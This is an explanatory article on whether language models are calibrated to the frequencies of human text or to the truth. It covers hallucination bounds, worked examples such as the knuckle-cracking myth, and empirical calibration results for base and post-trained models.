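# Calibration to human text versus calibration to the truth in language models

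## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It is calibrated if outcomes occur about as often as its probabilities predict, for example if about 70% of the outcomes it gives a probability of 70% occur. The outcome can be either that somebody wrote the words or that the words are true. These often coincide because people write many true things. But where people commonly write something false, a model can be perfectly calibrated to human text while giving the falsehood a high probability.

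### Tokens, base models and post-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch. After "tuna", a good predictor should put some probability on "sandwich" and some on "salad". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To generate text, the model picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Kalai and Vempala point out that most sentences like the one about the tuna sandwich would be false if a model made them up, however plausible each word is in its place.

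The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. For text, the model is trained to predict the next token. Its penalty is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the sentence is true. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.7, the penalty is 0.36, compared with 3.0 for a probability of 0.05.

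Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may train it on chosen examples, reward the kinds of output that human raters prefer, or, for mathematics and code, reward answers that a checker can confirm. These methods all change the token probabilities, so a finding about the base model's calibration may not hold for the assistant.

### The weather forecaster's 70%

Kalai and Vempala trace the idea of calibration to the statistician Philip Dawid, who introduced it in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated at 70% if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and calibrated overall if forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on match the frequency of rain in the same way. A single dry day after a 70% forecast doesn't prove the forecaster is miscalibrated, because about 30 in 100 such days should be dry.

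Whether the forecaster is calibrated depends on which days we count. Suppose the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on 100 winter days and 100 summer days, and it rained on 80 of the winter days and 60 of the summer days. It rained on 140 of the 200 days, which is exactly 70%, but the forecasts were too low in winter and too high in summer. Calibration also depends on whether rain means a shower at the airport or one anywhere in the county. A claim that someone is calibrated means little unless it specifies the set of cases and the outcome.

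Calibration is also a weak requirement. Kalai and Vempala note that a forecaster who just repeats the annual average is calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, that forecaster would announce a 30% chance of rain every morning. A second forecaster might announce 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the rest, and it might in fact rain on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

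### The calibration chart and the expected calibration error

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe how to check calibration on multiple-choice questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They collect the probabilities the model gave to all the answer options, right and wrong, sort them from lowest to highest, and split them into 10 groups of equal size. They then plot each group as a point on a chart, with the group's average probability on the horizontal axis and the fraction of its options that the answer key marks as correct on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the probabilities in that group were too high.

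The expected calibration error squeezes the chart into one number. With x for a group's average probability, y for its fraction correct and N for the number of groups, it is the average gap between them:

ECE = (|y₁ − x₁| + |y₂ − x₂| + … + |y_N − x_N|) / N

Here is an invented case with five groups instead of 10.

| Group | Average probability (x) | Fraction correct (y) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
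| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The gaps add up to 0.20, so the expected calibration error is 0.04, which means the probabilities are off by four percentage points on average. Papers compute this error differently. Kadavath and colleagues use only the model's top choice on each question when they compute the error, though not when they draw the chart, and this gives a larger number than using all the options would. They also report a version that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. In the invented case this version is 0.051, because squaring gives more weight to the big gap in the last group.

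The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no outcome, so whoever runs the test has to choose which one to count on the vertical axis.

### Calibrated to text, calibrated to the truth

One way to measure a language model's calibration is to compare its probabilities with the tokens that came next. A model that passes this test is calibrated to text, meaning that its probabilities match how often people write each continuation in that context. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) define full calibration this way, so that whenever the model gives a token 70%, that token comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model made that exact prediction. Like the lazy forecaster, a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency is fully calibrated, as they point out.

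Real base models capture far more than overall frequencies, and they still come close to this standard. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 publicly available models, meaning that they adjusted the probabilities afterwards to remove systematic error. This reduced log loss on fresh text by less than 0.34%, and the reduction would have been noticeably larger if the original models had been badly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* even treats one form of calibration as a measure of how close a model's distribution is to that of its pre-training text.

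A model is calibrated to the truth if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true.

Now suppose a large collection of text contains 1,000 passages with the words "Cracking your knuckles causes", and nothing earlier in the passages helps predict the next word. In 700 of them the next word is "arthritis", which we assume is a single token. In 200 it is "no", as in "no lasting harm", and the remaining 100 continue in other ways. A perfect predictor of this text gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.7. On a chart of predicted probability against how often the predicted token came next, that prediction lies exactly on the diagonal.

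The counts are made up, but the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is common. deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano (2011), in *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis*, call it a common urban legend, and Arthritis UK's *Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?* (2025) introduces it with "We've all been told". The evidence goes against it. deWeber and colleagues compared 135 people whose X-rays showed hand osteoarthritis with 80 people whose X-rays did not. Knuckle crackers made up 18.0% of those with the disease and 23.2% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and people who had cracked their knuckles more often or for longer were no worse off. An earlier study they summarise, of 300 people over 45, found hand osteoarthritis in 16% of both crackers and non-crackers. Arthritis UK also describes Donald Unger, a Californian doctor who cracked the knuckles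 of only his left hand for more than 60 years and developed no arthritis in it.

Unger's sample was one person, and deWeber and colleagues studied only people who had needed a hand X-ray, so both could have missed a small effect. Still, 0.7 is much too high as a probability that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, even though it is exactly right as a prediction of the next word. It measures how often people write that word in this context, not how likely the claim is to be true. New medical findings would change the number only by changing what people write.

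Giving one false claim a probability of 0.7 does not show that a model is miscalibrated to the truth, because calibration can only be measured over a set of claims. Imagine 100 sentences like the one about knuckles, each on a different subject and each with one claim that 700 of 1,000 passages assert. A perfect predictor of text gives each claim a probability of 0.7. If 70 of the claims are true, the predictor is also calibrated to the truth on this set. If the sentences come from a book of popular myths and only 10 of the claims are true, the predictor is just as well calibrated to text, but its probabilities are 60 percentage points too high as estimates of truth.

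*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that the two kinds of calibration coincide for probabilities of events only if the training text consists solely of faithful reports and mentions each event as often as it happens in the world. Wagner and Abend consider this uncommon, and give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that completes sentences about coin flips reproduces how often writers report heads, which could be any number. A model that developers reward for guessing the result correctly should put all its probability on heads. Someone who wants the actual chance needs the model to give 0.6. The reward case is one reason to expect post-training to move probabilities away from text frequencies without matching them to the frequencies in the world.

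A token's probability also differs from a claim's probability, because people can word one claim in many ways. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the simplest rule for finding a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is to ask the model and read off the probability of the token "Yes". The paper finds the rule implausible because other tokens also express agreement. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens, so in the knuckle example "arthritis" and "joint disease" would count together. This solves the wording problem, but the model is still calibrated to text, because they compare its probabilities with how often naturally occurring language contains each piece of information. Their analysis avoids popular falsehoods by assuming that the training text has no factual errors.

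### Reading a probability as confidence

The distinction has practical consequences because AI companies let customers see token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's models, describes them as "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and suggests accepting an answer only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90%. In the guide's example, a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral, and "Neutral" gets about 98%. The advice seems reasonable for that task, since whether a sentence is neutral is largely a matter of how people would describe it. It works less well for facts, such as those about joints. If 950 passages in 1,000 repeated a myth, a base model calibrated to text would give the myth a probability of about 95%, so the myth would pass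 the 90% threshold and the correction would fall far below it.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) also recommends using these probabilities to gauge confidence, but warns that confidence measures certainty, "not whether the classification is correct". In one of its examples, a model judges whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article covers only in part, the model gave its answer a probability above 99%, though it answered "False" for one and "True" for the other. Both guides deal with post-trained models, whose probabilities are no longer plain text frequencies, so the calculation with 950 passages does not apply to them directly. Anyone who wants to read their 90% as a 90% chance of being true still needs to test it against the truth.

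In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out an argument that a base model that gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.7 is not making a mistake. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only on text are defective if they lead to the wrong probabilities for the next token. A false picture of the world is therefore not defective if it predicts the text well. On this argument, a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think later training can change that, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. They also propose a way to work out strength of belief from next-token probabilities. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* argues that it is not obvious that anyone can infer a model's degree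 of confidence from its output probabilities without a further principle linking the two.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2022 study, which supplied the method for the chart. They compared models' probabilities with the answer keys of exam and trivia questions, a standard their introduction describes as "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". Among the limitations, they note that pre-training is a form of human imitation and that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'". Most questions make the two hard to separate. One of their sample questions asks for the first president of the United States. Books, websites, the answer key and the historical record all give George Washington, so a chart built from such questions looks the same whether the model's probabilities follow the text or the facts. Separating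 the two requires questions for which people often write the wrong answer, such as those in TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions.

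## What next-token training makes a model estimate

Minimising the log loss means matching the frequencies of the training text.

### Splitting the log loss in two

Take one context, such as "Cracking your knuckles causes". Let p(x) be the share of passages in which token x comes next, and m(x) the probability the model gives to x. The penalty is −ln m(x) when x comes next, which happens in a share p(x) of the passages, so the average penalty is

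average log loss = −Σ p(x) ln m(x)

where Σ means adding up over every token in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits this into two parts:

average log loss = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / m(x))

The first part is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable the next token is to someone who knows every frequency, and training cannot reduce it because it does not depend on m. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, so minus the divergence is at most Σ m(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. It equals zero only if m(x) = p(x) for every token. The best possible model therefore gives each token a probability equal to the share of passages in which it comes next.

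In the invented collection of 1,000 knuckle passages, the shares were 0.7 for "arthritis", 0.2 for "no" and 0.1 for everything else, treated here as one outcome to simplify the arithmetic. The table compares a model that matches these shares with one that follows the medical evidence.

| Model | "arthritis" | "no" | Other | Entropy | Divergence | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
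| Matches the text | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Follows the evidence | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 2.36 |

The better-informed model's loss is almost three times as high, and training would push its probabilities back towards those in the first row. The formula contains only p and m, with no term for the truth.

Training a model to predict one token at a time doesn't change what it estimates. Kalai and Vempala note that the log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so fitting tokens and fitting whole documents are the same objective. Some researchers have blamed false output on token-by-token generation, because a model can start a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala accept that this might happen in practice because computation is limited, but they reject token-by-token generation as a statistical explanation for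 false output.

Real models only approach the true conditional distribution of the text, but according to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), their predictions should converge to it given enough data, a flexible enough network and effective optimisation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect rough calibration even without a perfect fit. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss equals the model's total probability for that group minus the group's actual share of the text. If the model gives the group 0.9 and its share is 0.7, the slope is 0.2, so slightly lowering s reduces the loss. Training that has settled at a minimum should already have made this simple correction.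 In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to groups of answers that share a meaning, where the correction is again towards the group's share of the text.

### A weighted average over authors

The share p pools the work of many writers. Sorting them into kinds gives the author mixture:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(answer | author, context)

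The first factor is the share of passages with this context that come from a given kind of author, and the second is how often that kind of author gives the answer. Suppose 75% of the knuckle passages come from people repeating what they have heard, who write "arthritis" 90% of the time, and 25% come from medical writers, who write it 10% of the time, perhaps while describing the myth. The probability of "arthritis" in the mixture is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

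In this example, most authors are confident that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and the rest are confident that it doesn't, so none of them is 70% sure. The probability would also be 0.7 if every author were unsure and wrote "arthritis" seven times out of ten. The weights also measure how much each kind of author writes in this context, which has no fixed relation to how reliable they are. If the medical writers stopped publishing, the model's ideal probability would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 without any new evidence about whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

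The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for any text and any way of sorting the authors, but a network may not compute anything like it. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) argues that if word order carried no information, predicting the next word would be equivalent to Bayesian inference about the hidden source of the text, with each new word updating the weights on the possible sources. Order matters in real language, so the paper claims only an approximate equivalence, for features such as topic.

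In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists 10 propositions that its one author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling the authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third, close to the equal thirds in the training text. The network's internal state partway through an article also encoded the kind of author, which a simple classifier identified from that state 98% of the time.

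Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual authors it imitates have them. The encyclopedia is much tidier than the web, where people write for many purposes and some text has no human author. Andreas also notes that models of the time often lost track of what they had written and contradicted themselves within a passage.

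### When shares of text match the truth

For a claim q, let f(q) be the share of relevant text that asserts it, and let t(q) be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect text model gives q the probability f(q). It is calibrated to the truth on a set of questions only if, for every value c,

the average of t(q) among claims with f(q) = c is equal to c.

If a model matches the distribution of human text perfectly, whether it is calibrated to the truth depends only on how what people wrote relates to the questions the evaluator chose.

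Suppose the model gives 0.9 to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions, because 90% of the text gives that answer. The popular answer is right on 900 of the questions and is a misconception on the other 100. The model's accuracy is therefore 90%, the same as its confidence, and its point on the calibration chart lies exactly on the diagonal. But its confidence is 10 percentage points too low on the 900 questions it gets right and 90 points too high on the 100 it gets wrong, and these errors cancel in the average.

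The cancellation depends on the mix of questions:

| Ordinary questions | Misconceptions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 10 points too low |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 90% | exactly right |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 50% | 40 points too high |
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% | 0% | 90 points too high |

The same model, with the same probabilities, produces every row. It is perfectly calibrated to text in all four.

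Scoring the model by log loss against the true answers would not expose the problem in the second row either. If the true answer gets the remaining 0.1 on each misconception, the average penalty is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. A forecaster who was 90% sure each time, and wrong on a random tenth of the questions, would get the same average penalty. The difference appears only when the questions are split by kind, which requires knowing which ones are misconceptions.

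The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues assumes that training has left no easy improvement on each question set taken separately. They consider this plausible for a set that resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. A set of questions about misconceptions, graded against the truth, fits that description poorly because its designers chose questions whose true answers contradict most of the text.

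Calibration to the truth also depends on whether writers make the same mistakes. If 1,000 writers each answer the same 1,000 questions, get 90% of them right and make independent mistakes, each question gets about 900 right answers. A perfect text model then has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of practically 100%. If the writers all copy from one book with 100 errors, they agree on every answer, and the model has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 90%. The writers are equally reliable in both cases, but the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. It would be calibrated to the truth only with an intermediate amount of copying, which the training objective does nothing to ensure. The two kinds of calibration nearly coincide for facts that almost everyone who writes about them gets right, such as the capital of France, where f and t are both close to 1.

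### Falsehoods from error-free text

A model can also generate falsehoods that nobody wrote. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must do so at a certain rate even if every statement in its training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They call any plausible statement of this kind a factoid, true or false, and the false ones hallucinations.

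The central quantity is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the number of documents. It estimates how much the text has left out. If one document is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest is exactly the monofact rate. The chance is nearly the same that the next document from the same source will contain a fact missing from the training text. If 200 facts appear once in 1,000 documents, roughly 20% of further documents should contain a new fact. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

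A calibrated model has to give unseen factoids about as much total probability as the source does, which is 20% here. But the model can't tell from the training text which unseen factoids are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false ones.

With n documents, and with a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

rate of falsehoods ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

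To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group factoids that the model gives similar probabilities and replace each factoid's frequency in the source with its group's average. They then add up the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities and halve the total, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a million documents have a monofact rate of 20%, the model's miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million false factoids for every true one. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 17% of the factoids the model generates are false.

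The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one factoid, and the documents are independent draws from a source that does not change.
- Every factoid in the source is true, and every true factoid has some chance of appearing.
- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity, and they also prove weaker versions of the bound that relax it.
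- The model generates text without a prompt.

The bound does not cover systematic facts because it relies on regularity, the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Neither 572 < 120,523 nor 120,523 < 572 may have appeared in the training text, but a model that has learned how to compare numbers can tell which is true. The bound is also weak for facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala expect this to include most references to books and articles, since authors advertise their work, so they suspect that invented references have another cause, such as the limited capacity of the network. No one can prove a much higher minimum in general, because a crude program that picks a random unseen factoid at the monofact rate, and otherwise repeats facts it has seen, is almost perfectly calibrated and produces falsehoods no more often than the monofact rate.

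*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the original assumptions, which include regularity, a model has almost no chance of generating a true statement that was not in its training text. That would rule out scientific discovery. The paper replaces regularity with a "frontier" of unseen candidates that the training data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out, so the same gaps in the data allow both discoveries and falsehoods. If each candidate on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, the model generates on average one discovery there for every falsehood. If the chance is 10%, it generates one for every nine. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models gave more correct new answers when more of the facts in their training sets appeared only once.

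The framework defines both truth and calibration by the source of the training text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, observe that the framework has no semantic notion of truth, since a fact is anything that source can produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. Repeating a myth from the source does not count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say they could define truth separately, with extra notation, and get the same bound.

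Das and Srivastava also prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods. Suppose there are at most K true statements and U unseen ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/U chance of being true, so a model that gives any probability to unseen statements will almost certainly give some to false ones. Within the framework, the only sure way to avoid falsehoods is to repeat the training text.

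Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate below the monofact rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In language models fine-tuned on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut false output by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups.

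Their paper is also an example of how easily the two meanings of calibration get mixed up. Miao and Kearns describe a model as calibrated if, among statements it gives a probability near q, a proportion q are factual. But their formula compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in the source. If a source consists of 10,000 equally common true statements, a perfect model gives each one a probability of 0.0001. This model fits the formula but not the description, because all of the statements are true.

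### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues derive a broader result by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half the items in the test are valid texts, drawn as they would be for training, and half are errors picked evenly from all E possible errors. The test accepts an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V valid texts in total, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

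where δ is the gap between the model's probability and the text's share from the rescaling argument, measured at the threshold 1/E. The test can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts many errors, each has a probability above 1/E, so the model must generate errors often. If it rejects many valid texts, a large share of the training text lies below the threshold, and for a calibrated model so does a large share of its own output. There are too few valid texts for such small probabilities to add up to much, so most of that output must be errors.

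The bound covers several kinds of mistakes. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the misclassification rate is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the test does little better than a coin toss, and the bound puts the error rate close to 100%. A model can also fail because its design cannot represent the pattern. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "was completely out of".

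The result also extends the earlier bound to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". It replaces the monofact rate with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, leaving out small correction terms. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples, the full formula gives about 18%, minus δ. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in the text and which models rarely get wrong. It also argues that removing errors from the training text and adding examples of "I don't know" would not solve most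 of the problem.

### Copied and invented falsehoods

These theorems assume error-free text, so they do not describe how a model learns a misconception. Kalai and colleagues discuss this in their 2025 paper under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". They say that large collections of text contain many factual errors, that base models may replicate them, and that the error rate may then be even higher than the bounds imply. They do not treat this formally because they consider the statistics self-evident. The replication follows from the split of the log loss, since a model with zero divergence reproduces each error as often as the text contains it.

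The same split separates the two causes of falsehoods. Copied falsehoods, also called imitative falsehoods, are part of the text's distribution, so even a model that matched it perfectly would reproduce them. Invented falsehoods come from the remaining divergence between the model and that distribution. If the text were error-free, a model that matched it exactly would never generate a falsehood, though Kalai and colleagues note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data. More text from the same sources should therefore reduce only the invented falsehoods, while correcting the text would reduce only the copied ones.

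The model's probabilities also differ between facts it has no information about and widely copied misconceptions. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Exactly one of the dates is right, so these probabilities are calibrated to the truth. The model produces a falsehood only when it has to pick a date, which will be wrong 364 times out of 365, as the low probability indicates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has had post-training, so the theory of base models doesn't strictly apply to it, but the varied answers are what the theory would suggest. With a widely copied misconception, the model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.9, so the probability doesn't indicate that the answer is likely to be wrong.

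Kalai and colleagues stress that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never produce a falsehood. Their inequality implies that such a program is miscalibrated, and they write in the *Nature* version that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means calibration to text. People seldom begin a sentence about someone's birthday and end it by saying they don't know the date, so a model that often does this is a worse predictor of text. Its probabilities for the dates can still be calibrated to the truth.

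## Calibration measured on exam and trivia questions

The usual evidence that base models are calibrated comes from tests that compare a model's probabilities with an answer key. Base models do well on these tests, and most post-trained models do worse. An answer key is a list of facts, but it is also text that people wrote to go with the questions, so a good score could reflect calibration to the truth or to human text.

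### Lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from several collections, including BIG Bench (a wide range of tasks) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter.

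The letters solve the wording problem because each letter is a single token that stands for one option, however people might word it. Calibration was worse with BIG Bench's default format, which has no letters.

When the answer options were labeled with letters, the points for the largest models lay close to the diagonal, even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions on which language models do badly. Accuracy and calibration had no obvious relation across the BIG Bench tasks. A model can be calibrated without knowing any answers, for example by giving each of four options 25%.

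Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt began with five example questions and their correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test itself, so the prompt showed what the questions looked like and that correct answers followed them.

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the removed option had been right. On MMLU, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and neither five nor 20 worked examples corrected this. The researchers point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires comparing concrete options, whereas "none of the above" requires judging each one separately. Another possible reason is that exam writers often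 include the phrase as filler, so a model calibrated to text would rarely choose it. This is a guess, and 20 examples in the prompt should have partly corrected such a tendency.

The models were better calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The researchers tested each question with its correct answer and with one randomly chosen wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

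### The effect of post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known charts of this kind. They show GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters A to D on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but the match was much worse after post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in models that Anthropic trained with human ratings. They largely fixed the calibration on three different tests by setting the temperature to 2.5, which means raising every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to total 1. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, this lowers the first to about 68% and raises the others to about 11%. Post-training had therefore made those models' probabilities too extreme, but answers with higher probabilities were still more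 likely to be right. The researchers warn that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

Newer open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured six models on MMLU in their base and post-trained versions. The expected calibration errors below cover all four options, so they are not directly comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who counted only the top choice.

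| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Error, base | Error, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The smaller Gemma base model got about half the questions wrong, yet its calibration error was only 0.06. Size improved calibration less consistently than in 2022, since the larger Gemma base model had a larger calibration error than the smaller one.

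The figures for the post-trained models come from prompts in the chat format these models normally use. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the plain prompts they had used for the base models. On average, post-training alone added 13 percentage points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another three.

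If the base version of a model is better calibrated, its probabilities might help correct those of the post-trained version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) tries this without an answer key. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, the method cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7%. The approach seems to suit multiple-choice questions better than open ones. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the probabilities that base models gave to the answers of five post-trained Qwen3 models yielded poor confidence estimates. Sampling the post-trained model repeatedly and checking how often it gave the same answer worked better on every dataset.

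### Free answers grouped by meaning

Most questions people ask a language model aren't multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on open questions by sampling. They asked a model each question 50 times, with five worked examples in the prompt, and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They used simple text matching to group most of the mathematics answers and another language model to group the rest. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model is right if that group's answer matches the key. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions it answers with that confidence.

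The experiments used four question sets, namely TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions meant to be hard), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics). They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all of the experiments. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of 2022.

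The table shows the errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct. The measure is a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

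The table leaves out the post-trained models' short answers, which had calibration errors above 0.94. An error that large is possible only if a model is nearly always certain and nearly always wrong. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded those responses, so the remaining answers may be an unusual sample.

When the base models reasoned step by step, they were miscalibrated in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. Suppose 30 of 50 worked solutions reach the right number and the other 20 scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its share, which is the model's confidence, is only 60%. On GSM8K this happened on most questions, so the models' accuracy was close to 100% and their confidence was well below it.

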